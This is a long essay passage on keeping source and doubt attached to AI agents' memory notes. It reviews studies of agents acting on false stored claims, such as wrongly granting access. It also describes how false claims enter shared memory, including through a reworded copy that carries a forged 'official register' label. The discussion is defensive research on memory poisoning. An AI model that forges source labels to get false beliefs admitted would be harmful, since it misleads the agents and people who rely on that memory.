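ODNI checks a random sample of assessments every year. Riehle (2025) explains in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* that two evaluators score each assessment from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard, then agree on a joint score, which a third evaluator reviews. If evaluators cannot agree on whether an assessment separates information from judgement, its author learns very little from the score.

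*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) describes the first published experiments on this. Forty-one postgraduate students used a slightly simplified version of ODNI's rating scale to rate 27 reports that other people had written about invented reasoning problems. Three students rated each report, and agreement between them was only 0.29 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Another 36 students then spent 45 minutes in small groups agreeing on scores for a sample report before rating others alone. Agreement rose to 0.61, and the correlation between the students' scores and those of experienced evaluators rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

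These figures are uncertain. The later agreement score is based on only ten reports, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.89. The figures also depend on the scoring method. When evidence and reasoning counted for more than communication, agreement was zero before practice and 0.49 after it.

Some of the improvement may have come from the study's design. The second experiment reused 13 of the original reports, chosen because the first students had disagreed about them most, and an unusually bad result tends to improve on a second attempt even if nothing has changed. Students who practised together also rated the same report, so they may have agreed because their group had settled on one reading of the standards. Another group might have settled on a different one. Their agreement would then resemble that of the two photo interpreters who had learned from the same manual.

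Practice clearly helped with the standards on expressing uncertainty, treating alternatives, discussing implications and using pictures and charts. It did not clearly help with the standard on separating information from judgement, and students still disagreed substantially about how well the reports described their sources. Marcoci and colleagues concluded that the scale can be fairly reliable when trained people use it in teams, and that no lone evaluator should use it. Professional evaluators may well do better than these students, because they have more training and discuss their scores, but nobody has published figures for them.

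A more serious objection is that the scores measure form. Tim van Gelder, who worked on the same research project, gives the standard on separating information from judgement as an example. To apply it properly, an evaluator has to work out what the author is assuming, which can be hard. A tired evaluator may instead look for phrases such as "we assume" and award points for them. The muddled paragraph about the port could then earn a good score if its author put "we assess" in front of every sentence, even though it would still contain an unsupported claim about coastal batteries.

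A good score also does not mean that the assessment was right. ODNI's evaluators do not grade the accuracy standard, because accuracy is so hard to determine. Riehle cites the former intelligence official Mark Lowenthal, who thinks that the standards help analysts avoid pitfalls but will not necessarily produce accurate analysis. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in its report on Iraq that meticulous analysis can be completely wrong and careless analysis completely right. However, Marcoci and colleagues mention a claim by the historian Richard Immerman that a small set of studies found a link between good technique and accuracy, though they could not obtain those studies.

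Grading accuracy directly also has problems, as the JIC found in 1951 when it reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. By Riehle's account, it counted 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as "not yet proved incorrect", a success rate of 89% if the undecided ones are left out. But the JIC had completely missed the Berlin blockade and the North Korean attack on South Korea, and the review could not count these failures because it covered only assessments the JIC had written. The reviewers also admitted that they had sometimes worded judgements so equivocally that they left a wide margin for error. An agency that rewarded accuracy alone might encourage more vague drafting.

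The objection about accuracy is weaker against separation than against the standards as a whole. A writer who separates a source's information from an assumption may reach the same wrong conclusion as one who mixes them up. The benefit should come later, when the source turns out to have lied and somebody has to find what depended on him. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving one group of analysts the muddled paragraph about the port and another group the separated version. A week later they could withdraw the clerk's report and see which group was better at changing the judgements that depended on it and leaving the others alone. No such experiment appears to have been published.

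## Keeping source and doubt attached to an agent's notes

Analysts can mark which sentences rest on a source, but the agent's note from the first section, "Backups run on Sundays," omitted both the user who said it and the user's doubt. One obvious remedy is to copy the intelligence services and store a grade with every note.

### What a grade would mean for an agent's note

An agent's notes come from at least five kinds of source, and a grade would rest on different evidence for each.

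| Source of the note | Possible basis for a reliability letter | Possible basis for a credibility number |
|---|---|---|
| A user | How often this user's earlier statements on the subject proved right | Whether the statement fits the user's files and what other people have said |
| A tool, such as a database query | The tool's known error rate, as with a military sensor | Whether a second tool gives the same result |
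| A web page | The kind of publisher and its record on the subject | Whether pages with a separate origin agree |
| Another agent | How many of its earlier claims passed a later check | Whether the evidence it cites supports the claim |
| The agent's own inference | None, because an inference is an assessment and not a report | How well the notes behind it support it |

An agent should store its own inference with a probability and pointers to the notes it depends on. Giving the inference a source-reliability letter would treat a conclusion as a source.

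A user may be the best source on her own preferences but know little about the servers. On the backup, she would get an F, and her remark would get a 6 if the agent had nothing to compare it with. If the agent then found a backup job set for Sunday in the server's schedule file, the remark should get a better number. The schedule shows only when the backup should run, so the agent would still need the log to learn whether it did.

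For web pages, *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, rates each type of publisher separately for each subject, unlike the Admiralty Code, which gives a source a single letter. Government health agencies get a 5 for medical claims, while mainstream health journalism gets a 3. These ratings apply to a whole class of publishers, not to a particular page.

The main difficulty is that grading a source from A to E requires a track record, which means somebody must later find out which of its claims were true. An agent seldom finds out. For example, its session may end without anyone telling it whether the backup ran on Sunday. F would therefore be the accurate grade for most of its sources.

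Some tasks produce their own checks, as when code passes or fails a test, or a negotiating partner keeps or breaks a promise. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses such events to build a track record for agents that negotiate repeatedly. After each round, a language model counts kept and broken commitments in the public transcript, along with factual claims that the record verified or contradicted. Ordinary code then turns the counts into a trust score. *Σ-Mem* (2026) traces the idea to systems such as TRAVOS (2006), which estimated trust from past interactions.

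Counts of a source's right and wrong claims are also more useful than a letter grade, because they show how confident to be in its rating. If a source was right in k of n checks and nothing else is known about it, a standard estimate of the chance that its next claim is right is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This gives 80% for a source that was right 7 times out of 8 and 87% for one that was right 70 times out of 80. One more mistake would lower the first estimate to 73%, but the second only to 86%. Letter grades might not show this difference, since both sources could get a B.

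Popularity cannot replace a record of how often a source has been right. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) compared upvotes with a language model's ratings of about 15,000 comments on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, and found almost no correlation (0.03). The ratings measured qualities such as reasoning and good faith, so they don't show whether the comments were true either.

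Models can usually tell which agents are reliable when they have a record of past interactions. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could use such a record to identify the most reliable of four other agents. On one set of exam questions, most models succeeded over 90% of the time. On a harder set, three stronger models still scored above 85%, while two small ones scored between 40% and 52.5%. Guessing would score 25%.

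### Confident wording and its effect on agents

Most notes will have no record behind them, so an agent has to judge them by their wording and any source they name. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested how agents respond to wording and to named sources. In one task, an agent decides whether Alice may open a resource. It can grant the request, deny it, or escalate it if it cannot reliably determine her clearance. Alice is a viewer, the lowest of four clearance levels, but the agent's memory lists her as an admin, the second highest. In the other task, an agent approves expenses against a budget that its memory overstates. Kwon ran both tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B.

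The false note about Alice could come from an ordinary remark. Kwon gave five versions of the remark to mem0 and LangMem, two memory products that rewrite conversations as short facts. One version was a passing mention, after a complaint about a broken coffee machine, that Alice had "made admin last Friday". From this, mem0 stored the note "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products turned all five versions into unqualified facts, while a control that saved the conversation word for word did not. Changing the language model inside mem0 made little difference, since each of the four models tested turned at least four of the five remarks into unqualified facts.

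None of these remarks contained a word like "probably", so "casual" describes them more accurately than Kwon's term, "hedged". A smaller test on Zep, which stores memories as a graph of linked facts, did use real hedges. In 12 attempts, Zep never recorded "probably an admin" as a plain fact, but it recorded 11 of 12 rumours that way. It also removed the attribution from all 12 claims that had one.

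An agent can wrongly grant requests even when nobody has lied to it. In some sessions, Alice really had been an admin and later lost the role. When the conversation included the correction, both mem0 and LangMem stored it, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When she lost the role outside the conversation, the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

Kwon then put different versions of the false claim directly into the agent's instructions to separate the effect of the source from the effect of the wording. The table shows the percentage of requests each model wrongly granted.

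| Wording | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Rumour has it that Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
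| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 81% figure reflects the mix of requests, because agents given a confident note granted everything an admin could have and refused only requests that needed the owner level. Citing an unnamed user as the source had the same effect on most models as citing an official record, but adding a word of doubt changed the decision. A confident note that understated Alice's clearance made all three models in that test refuse requests they should have granted, so the agents were not simply inclined to say yes. In the budget task, the rate of improper approval was 38% for all three confident wordings on every model.

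Sources did matter in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), where every model preferred information with a named source to information without one. But those models were choosing between conflicting answers, while Kwon's agents had a single note. Naming a source may help an agent choose between two conflicting claims without making it doubt a claim that nothing contradicts.

Some expressions of doubt also failed to make agents more cautious. On four of the five models, "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many wrong grants as the same claim without "reportedly". Kwon read the agents' explanations for some of these grants. Sonnet's explanations mentioned the weak evidence in 18 of 19 cases, though it still granted the requests, while those from GPT-4o-mini and Llama never mentioned it.

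#### Warning labels and a second source

An intelligence service that grades its reports expects readers to notice the grade. Kwon tested the simplest equivalent, an "unverified" tag beside the note. Without the tag, the access agents wrongly granted 77% of requests in this test. With it, the rate fell to 18% for Sonnet and 33% for Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama, and it didn't change for the other two models. The tag also caused needless escalations when the note was true. Haiku escalated 74% of the requests it should have decided itself, and Sonnet escalated 42%.

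Explicitly telling the agents not to trust the note reduced wrong grants to zero on every model. But when the note was correct, every model escalated every request instead of deciding it.

These results do not show that grades would fail. Kwon attached the same warning to true and false notes, so no reader could have used it to tell them apart. A grading system gives different notes different grades, and Kwon did not test whether agents would use those differences well.

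Giving the agent a second source worked better. When Kwon added a staff directory, the three models tested made every decision correctly without escalating. However, the models were told that the directory was authoritative, and it was always right, so they hardly needed the note. The experiment did not test weighing two doubtful sources, which would be harder.

Kwon also changed the instructions for writing notes, so that the model kept any doubt or attribution in the stored sentence. On remarks that Kwon classed as hedged hearsay, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%. The model still stored confident statements from a proper authority as confident, and the agent still acted on them. The change helps when sources are honest, but not when a liar states a false claim confidently.

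### Tests on newer models

Kwon invented all the scenarios and used few for each condition, often between 4 and 16, so the percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong in real use. Three of the five models date from 2024. Small differences in wording also had large effects. GPT-4o-mini ignored a tag explaining that nobody had reconciled the budget figure, but made no improper approvals in another test when similar words were part of the note itself.

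Newer models may handle doubt better. Kwon also tested GPT-5.4, which granted nothing when notes contained "probably" or "unverified" and only 5% when they contained hearsay. GPT-5.4-mini still granted 41% on hearsay. Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of experiments on the strongest models of late 2026, but several studies have tested how newer models use information about a source.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting reports and each source's track record. One source had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how much each model's choices changed. GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time, a change of 100 percentage points. The change was 33 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for GPT-5.4 and zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Yet when asked directly, all four identified the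 better source at least 98% of the time.

The researchers did not define a correct choice, but likelihood ratios suggest one. If there are two possible answers, a source that is right 7 times in 8 has a ratio of 7, and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. The better source's answer then has an 88% chance of being true, so a model that picks the likelier answer should switch every time, as GPT-6 Sol did. The other models identified the better source but made less use of that information, or none. Learn2Discern, a benchmark described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), also distinguishes misjudging a real news site's reliability from failing to use a correct judgement of it.

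Zhang and Lu's team also tried to make three Qwen models use the records. Restating the facts in prose increased the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in one model and from 5 to 14 in another. Arranging the same facts as a ledger added little. Adding a rule for how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. None of these changes made much difference in the third and smallest model.

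Stating a source's reliability as a number also has uneven effects. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to a source. The table gives the percentage of each model's correct answers that changed to the suggested wrong answer.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% | "A subject expert" |
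|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 37 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 | 9 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 28 | 26 | 37 |

Qwen was as likely to follow a source that was usually wrong as one that was usually right. All four models followed the unnamed expert more than a source with a stated accuracy of 90%, so the label "expert" can outweigh a good record. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) similarly found that models follow human experts more than other language models, although its experts were only descriptions in the prompt. Ravikiran and Vohra had the four models answer without written reasoning, which may have made them easier to sway.

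Some models also fail to discount a worthless source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models moved towards a hint even when its source was right only 25% of the time, which is no better than chance with four options.

The form of a note can change how firmly a model holds a belief. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine openly available models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as the full sequence or as a count of heads and tails. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so each should count for as much as 64 new tosses. The sequence counted for 20 to 53, depending on the model, and the summary for 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64. When a model first wrote out the counts in its reasoning, both forms counted for 58 to 67. A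 note about a source's record should therefore include the counts, and an agent may use them better if it writes them out again before deciding.

### Two designs that keep evidence apart from inference

A memory can also store original evidence and conclusions as different kinds of entry, as intelligence services do with raw reports and assessments. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, describe such a design, called MEMIR. It has three main kinds of entry:

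- Spans are verbatim pieces of the conversation.
- Cues are names, times and topics that help the agent find things.
- Claims are factual statements that a language model writes from the conversation.

In MEMIR, only claims can count as fact, and each claim must point to at least one span that supports it. When a search finds a span or a cue, the software follows its link to a claim, and discards any span or cue that has no such link. The model that answers the question then receives each claim with its supporting words and dates, and is instructed to report insufficient evidence if these are not enough. In one example, a user planned something for 3 p.m. and later moved it to 4 p.m. MEMIR retrieved both claims, used the second to answer, and kept the first as history.

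On BEAM-100K, a test with 400 questions about very long conversations, MEMIR scored 48.26 out of 100 and the best rival 40.68. It did better in all ten categories, including recognising when the conversation did not contain an answer (37.5 against 25) and resolving contradictions (32.3 against 20.6). On LoCoMo, another test of conversational memory, it led on most measures but not on questions that combine several facts. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 70.2 on those questions, as judged by a language model, against 74.8 for the best rival. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning across several claims still depends on the model that answers.

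MEMIR would not automatically have protected Alice's employer, because the remark that she "made admin last Friday" is a span that supports a claim that she is an admin. The advantage is that the answering model can see the casual remark beside the claim, though Kwon's results suggest that some models would ignore it.

The other design, *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026), gives every entry an origin tag, a creation time and a pointer to its evidence. The tags distinguish, for example, dialogue and documents from inference. The system has three stores: a timeline of events, a graph linking people and projects to those events, and a set of documents about lasting facts such as the user's preferences. It builds the documents directly from notes the user has curated, without having a model extract facts from conversations. It also keeps inferred experience separate from facts read in sources,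 and records a correction beside the old version instead of overwriting it.

A "citation lock" lets the agent cite only entries it has opened. Each claim in an answer needs support from one of those entries, or the agent must decline to answer. Software can check whether the agent opened an entry, but deciding whether the entry supports the claim takes judgement, and a model can get that wrong. Zhu and Wu's claim that the lock structurally excludes fabrication is therefore too strong.

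Agent Zero Memory scored 95.60% on LongMemEval, a test with 500 questions, and 93.60% on LoCoMo, ahead of the best rivals by 0.73 and 1.10 percentage points. The LongMemEval lead is about four questions in a single run, which could easily be luck. Zhu and Wu also took the rivals' scores from published reports, and such scores depend heavily on the set-up. They list mem0 at 92.5% on LoCoMo, but it scored between 48 and 71 in the four categories with GPT-4.1-mini in Jin and colleagues' comparison. Zhu and Wu did not test the system without its origin tags or citation lock, so it is unclear whether either one helped.

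A pointer to evidence can also mislead an auditor. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes what influenced an action from what supported it. A log may correctly show that a false note caused an action, even though the note did not support it. The survey found no benchmark among those it catalogued that tests the whole chain of provenance.

### Checking a note before storing it

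Both designs depend on whether the cited words support the stored claim. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 notes that language models had written from long conversations. Each note cited the passages it was based on. They compared each note first with the cited passages alone and then with up to 12 more passages from earlier in the conversation.

Nearly half of the notes looked unsupported when judged from their citations alone. The wider history supported about 60% of these, so they only lacked a complete list of sources. About a fifth of all notes remained unsupported. One described a woman who hoped to found a sports academy as "actively building" it, and her generally supportive friends as supporters of the academy. The conversation gave some basis for each part of this note, but not for the combination. Two language models judged whether each note had support,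 with a further check when they disagreed, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of the labels.

Liu and Zhao then tested **admission**, the decision whether to let a claim into a memory that later steps or other agents will rely on. Three models each decided whether to admit 391 of the notes, 78 of which were unsupported. The table gives the percentage of those 78 that each model admitted.

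| Gatekeeper | Cited passages only | Wider history | Wider history, with each part of the claim checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 85 | 81 | 77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 67 | 77 | 59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83 | 90 | 88 |

The gatekeepers also admitted 84% to 97% of the valid notes, so admission did little to distinguish good notes from bad ones. Before the check, 20% of the notes were unsupported. Among the admitted notes, 14% to 19% were unsupported, depending on the model and method. An "admitted" stamp therefore has a likelihood ratio between about 1.1 and 1.6, which would make it almost useless as a credibility grade.

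A valid note often draws on passages from different conversations, so a gatekeeper that requires a single passage to support the whole note will reject good notes. But several plausible passages can also make a note that combines them wrongly look well supported. In a controlled experiment, the models accepted 65% to 88% of invalid notes when the history contained plausible passages, and at most 10% when irrelevant passages replaced them.

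Stricter checking led some gatekeepers to reject valid notes. When the gatekeepers had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, the share of valid notes admitted fell from 93% to 3% for Gemma and from 97% to 36% for Llama, but hardly changed for Qwen. In a later test, removing a valid note needed to answer a question raised the rate of wrong answers by more than 90 percentage points, about as much as supplying a distorted one.

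A note may also change after admission, because software often rewrites stored notes to save space. Liu and Zhao followed notes through repeated rewriting and counted how often a plan or possibility was restated as a fact, or a fact as a plan or possibility. With Gemma, the rate rose from 16% when the notes were first written to 78% by the fourth round, and with Qwen it rose from 12% to 93%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not explain the whole increase. The pattern resembles the layering in the Iraq estimate, where the word "might" disappeared.

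### Making the agent act on the label

Human readers gave the Admiralty Code's letters very different meanings, but they tended to treat a better letter as better. Developers can't assume an agent will do the same. A grade such as F6 beside a confident sentence could have as little effect as Kwon's "unverified" tag had on GPT-4o-mini. It seems safer to write the doubt into the sentence, give the source's record as counts, and include a rule for weighing them. Developers would then need to test each new model by changing only the grade and seeing whether the decision changes. They should also check that the agent still acts on good notes, because an agent that escalates everything would pass a test that counted only wrong grants.

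When an agent attempts a dangerous action, ordinary software can enforce the labels on its notes, whatever the model does with them. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a memory that labels each stored block by origin, such as text the user typed, text the user confirmed, text the agent composed or untrusted material. A model's summary of untrusted material stays untrusted. Sensitive tools accept only text that the user typed or confirmed for that exact use. The system's machine-checked proofs assume that the labels are correct. The labels also show only who supplied the text, not whether it is true. If a user types that Alice is an admin, the claim gets a trusted label even if she lost the role last week.

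The backup note could therefore read: "A user thought that backups run on Sundays and suggested asking Priya. Nobody has checked." The agent could repeat this to anyone who asked about the schedule. If somebody told it to delete last week's files because a backup existed, the software would block the deletion until the agent had opened the backup log.

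## Counting origins and withdrawing notes in an agent's memory

Blocking a deletion until the agent opens the backup log protects against one bad note, but most notes never trigger such a check. Suppose the user makes his remark about Sunday backups on a Monday, and the agent's daily note again leaves out his doubt and his advice to ask Priya. On Friday a model condenses the week's notes into a summary with the line "Server backup: every Sunday." The next week the agent writes a handover file for a second agent and includes "The server backs up weekly, on Sunday." A month later the second agent searches the memory for "backup" and finds three records that agree but have different dates and wording. By the earlier arithmetic, three independent sources would raise the claim's probability from 10% to 88%, while one source and two copies raise it only to 31%.

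To see that there is only one origin, the agent needs a link from each record to whatever the model used to write it.

| Record | Written from | Where the links end |
|---|---|---|
| Daily note | The user's message on Monday | The user's guess |
| Weekly summary | The daily note | The user's guess |
| Handover file | The weekly summary | The user's guess |
| Note that a backup job is set for Sunday | The server's schedule file | The schedule file |

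Ordinary software can follow each record's links back to its origin and count the different origins. The first three records share one origin, and the schedule file adds a second. Each origin should identify the person as well as the message, because a user who repeats his guess on Thursday has sent two messages but is still one source. If the handover file had lost its link, it would look like a new origin, so it is safer not to count a record without links until somebody finds out where it came from.

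These links record only copying inside the memory. If the user took his guess from an old wiki page and the agent later reads the same page, the software will count two origins instead of one.

### A test of what a team of agents should share

The problem grows when several agents write to one memory, because each can restate what another has stored. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, which tests rules for deciding which claims may enter such a memory. In its main part, six agents work for six rounds. In each round, an agent reads the beliefs the team already shares, along with any documents it receives, and proposes claims. An admission rule then determines whether each claim enters the shared memory. After the last round, a separate reader answers a question using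 only that memory.

All the stories are invented, so the researchers know which claims are true and which documents copy others. In one story, two agents receive conflicting reports about whom a county board appointed as its head. Two rounds later, a third agent receives local records that settle the matter. The team ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, the same model played the agents and the reader.

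The table gives the range across the four models. The last column covers only stories that contained a true answer.

| Admission rule | Reader gave the false answer | Reader gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Admit nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Admit everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote: admit a claim if at least one cited source supports it and nothing the rule can see contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
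| A language model decides | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Three rules that discount copies | 11–18% | 13–17% |
| Source-type gate: admit a claim if a recent official document supports it and nothing contradicts it | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The rules that discount copies admitted only 12% to 33% of the false claims, but they also admitted only 5% to 13% of the true ones. The simplest rule required two supporting sources after merging near-identical texts, so it rejected any true claim that had only one source. Readers therefore had the right answer in about one story in six.

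The source-type gate was the only rule in the table that kept false answers below 10% while still letting readers answer most questions. Li and colleagues report false-answer rates of 22% to 47% for the other rules that still let readers answer. With Claude Opus 5 as judge, the rate was 19%, but readers gave the true answer only 40% of the time.

#### What the reader did with a false belief

When the memory held one false belief and no true one on the subject, readers repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. This is partly because the instructions told the reader that the beliefs were vetted and that it must use nothing else, so it could not check them and was not prompted to doubt them. When the memory was empty, the reader answered "unknown" every time. In a system built this way, as many are, the accuracy of the answers depends heavily on which beliefs are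 admitted to memory.

A true belief beside the false one helped, much as the staff directory did in Kwon's experiment. Readers gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and both answers in another 46. When both beliefs were present, Qwen mentioned the false value in 60% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 16%. The protection seemed to weaken as false beliefs accumulated. With three or more false beliefs against one true one, readers gave only a false answer in 42% of cases, but there were only 24 such cases.

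#### Copies, rewording and forged labels

The researchers then gave one agent two documents at once, a false claim and a copy of it. The rules that discount copies blocked every word-for-word copy. When the copy was reworded, it usually counted as a second source, and readers gave the false answer in 65% to 72% of runs.

The source-type gate blocked both kinds of copy as long as they carried the label "web text". When the researchers instead labelled the reworded copy as a document from an official register, readers gave the false answer in 70% of runs, about as often as under the other rules. The gate relied on the label and did not detect copying, so a false label defeated it. It also did not help when no official document existed. In one such group of stories, its readers never gave the true answer.

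Anyone who can choose a document's label can therefore choose what such a gate admits. The software that fetches a document should label it by where it came from, regardless of what the text says about itself, and summaries should inherit the label, as they do in PerMIT. But a correct label would not reveal an error in an official register.

Two further rules show how much it would help to detect copies more reliably. One compared the meaning of two texts instead of their wording, and admitted only 10% of the reworded false claims. But it could mistake real corroboration for copying, because two honest witnesses who say the same thing would also match in meaning.

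The other rule used the true record of which document copied which, something no real system would have. It blocked every copy, whether the claim was true or false. When the second source was independent, it admitted 95% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones, so even a perfect record of origins did not help it separate true claims from false.

The researchers deliberately wrote stories in which two independent sources made the same mistake, and such cases should be rarer outside the benchmark. If two independent sources each affirm one false claim in five, they will both affirm a given false claim only 4% of the time. The experiment shows that independent sources can be wrong together, but it doesn't measure how often they are.

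#### Repetition, merging and the limits of the benchmark

The researchers also measured how much of what the agents said was repetition. When they stopped the Claude agents from reading the shared memory, the number of claims fell from 8.3 to 2.2 per run. The number of false beliefs in the memory barely changed, from 28 to 27 across 60 runs, because the memory in this test admitted every claim, so each falsehood entered the first time it appeared. Repetition did add agreement, but nobody has yet tested whether this would let more falsehoods past a rule that counts supporters.

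Merging duplicates does not solve the problem either. The product mem0 merges a new memory into an old one when they match, which would turn the three backup records into one. In the benchmark, merging removed many repeated entries, but about as many runs ended with a false belief in the memory as without merging.

A second part of the benchmark compared the rules' decisions with a fixed answer key on 400 test cases. The best hand-written rule chose the right action in 37% of them, language models in 41% to 48%, and two simple statistical models trained on similar cases in about 65%. So the evidence contained information the rules didn't use. But the statistical models had learned from the benchmark's own answer key and might do worse elsewhere.

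These percentages don't measure how often real teams of agents go wrong, since the stories are fiction. Every rule also either admitted a claim as a vetted belief or left it out. A memory could instead store the claim as "one source, unchecked", which would keep the true claims that the strict rules threw away. Kwon's experiments suggest that developers would have to test whether their model acts on that label.

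### Repeated observations in agents' work logs

Agents also store lessons from their own work, such as "this test suite needs a restart after each change." If five agents report the same lesson, they may have discovered it separately, or they may have received the same prompt, run the same faulty tool or read the same old note. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes a procedure called GovMem that tries to tell these cases apart. It groups observations that share a prompt, tool, earlier event or piece of context, and does not count the members of a group as separate votes. It then looks for evidence against the lesson and for limits on where it applies, such as one version of a program. Finally, it stores the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person.

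People labelled 120 candidate lessons from the researchers' own project as safe or unsafe to store. A simpler rule, which counted sources and checked where the lesson applied, stored 105 of them, and 37% of those were unsafe. GovMem stored 31, and one of those (3%) was unsafe. But it sent 83 of the 120 candidates (69%) to a person and stored only 45% of the good lessons by itself. On the 35 candidates the researchers held back for a final test, 11% of the lessons it stored were unsafe, though that figure has a very wide margin of error.

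Qi and colleagues report that a cruder rule did about as well as GovMem. It sent every candidate with dependent or unclear evidence to a person and applied the simpler rule to the rest. It stored 88% of the good lessons, about 3% of what it stored was unsafe, and people had to review only 49% of the candidates. GovMem's extra analysis leaves a more detailed record of the reasons for its decisions, but this comparison gives little other reason to prefer GovMem.

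The same crude rule is one of the three that discounted copies in the Correlated Promotion Benchmark, where readers gave the true answer at most 17% of the time. One difference is that the benchmark had nobody to review the claims the rule found doubtful. Caution about copies seems to work when somebody has time to check the doubtful claims, since a claim held for review is in practice rejected if nobody reviews it.

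Lessons from other people's coding agents were worse. Reviewers examined 133 candidates and judged none safe to store automatically, not even the 11 that had passed an automatic check for verification. The supposed evidence was usually routine output from a testing program, a list of files, or the agent's own account of what it was trying to do. The words "tests passed" near a claim are therefore poor evidence that anybody tested the claim. The researchers had picked these 133 because they were influential or doubtful, so coding agents may still learn some things worth keeping.

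### An agent that reads its own answers

An agent can produce false agreement on its own. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, gave an agent ten records about one invented fact, such as a company's revenue. In the main experiment, nine of the ten contained the same wrong figure, which differed from the true one by a digit. At each of 150 steps, the software picked eight records at random, asked the agent for the figure, and added its answer to the store as a new record. The software never deleted any records.

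Of 220 runs with five small and medium-sized models, 173 ended with mostly false records, 39 with mostly true ones and only 8 in between. The outcome depended heavily on the agent's first answers. In two runs with the same model, seven of the eight records the agent saw at the first step were false. In one run it gave the true figure anyway, and the store ended 7% false. In the other it copied the false figure, and the store ended 99% false, with nearly all the agreeing records written by the agent itself.

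The researchers tried several remedies:

- A consistency check admitted a new answer only if it agreed with the majority. When the store began mostly false, the check kept out the corrections, and every model ended with a store more than 99% false. When the store began mostly true, the check did no harm.
- Marks showing where a record came from made no difference unless true and false records tended to carry different marks.
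- Adding 15 true records helped more the earlier they came. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 20% when all 15 came at the start, 33% when they were spread out, 40% when they came at the end and 47% without any.

The last comparison used only 15 runs for each schedule, but the schedules ranked in the same order in a larger repeat. In another test, adding 45 true records at the end was no better than adding none. This suggests asking Priya about the backup on Monday, before the guess has passed through two summaries, instead of a month later.

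How the agent searches also changes the outcome. Chen and colleagues replaced random selection with a common method that ranks records by similarity to the question. When the store began 10% false, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3%. When it began 90% false, every run ended mostly false. The ranked search kept returning much the same records, so the store's initial majority, true or false, grew. Models had some protection when the records concerned real facts, because they could sometimes answer correctly without the store. When every record they saw was false, they copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar capital cities and 41% for the most familiar.

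The experiment allowed no deletions, so an agent could only dilute its mistakes by adding more records. The obvious alternative is to delete a false record and anything that depended on it.

### Beliefs that fall with their reasons

Computer scientists worked out how to do this in the 1970s. Doyle outlined a program that records the reasons for each of its beliefs in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977), and described it fully in a 1979 paper. In a **truth maintenance system**, every belief has a list of justifications, and each justification names the other beliefs it needs. A justification can also require that some belief be absent, as in "the backup ran, unless there is an error report." The program holds a belief as long as at least one of its justifications is satisfied.

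Suppose the agent believes that it may delete last week's files. Its justification is that a backup exists, which it believes because backups run on Sundays, which it believes because the user said so. Priya then says that the Sunday job was cancelled in spring. The system proceeds as follows:

1. It withdraws the belief that backups run on Sundays.
2. It follows the links forward and suspends everything that depended on that belief, including the permission to delete.
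3. It looks for another working justification for each suspended belief. If the agent had also opened a log showing a complete copy from Wednesday, the belief that a backup exists would return, and so would the permission.
4. It leaves the other beliefs alone.

This does for an agent what a recall notice should do for readers of a withdrawn report, and the second step doesn't depend on anyone remembering who read what. The suspended beliefs stay on file, so the system can restore them without working everything out again if Priya turns out to be wrong.

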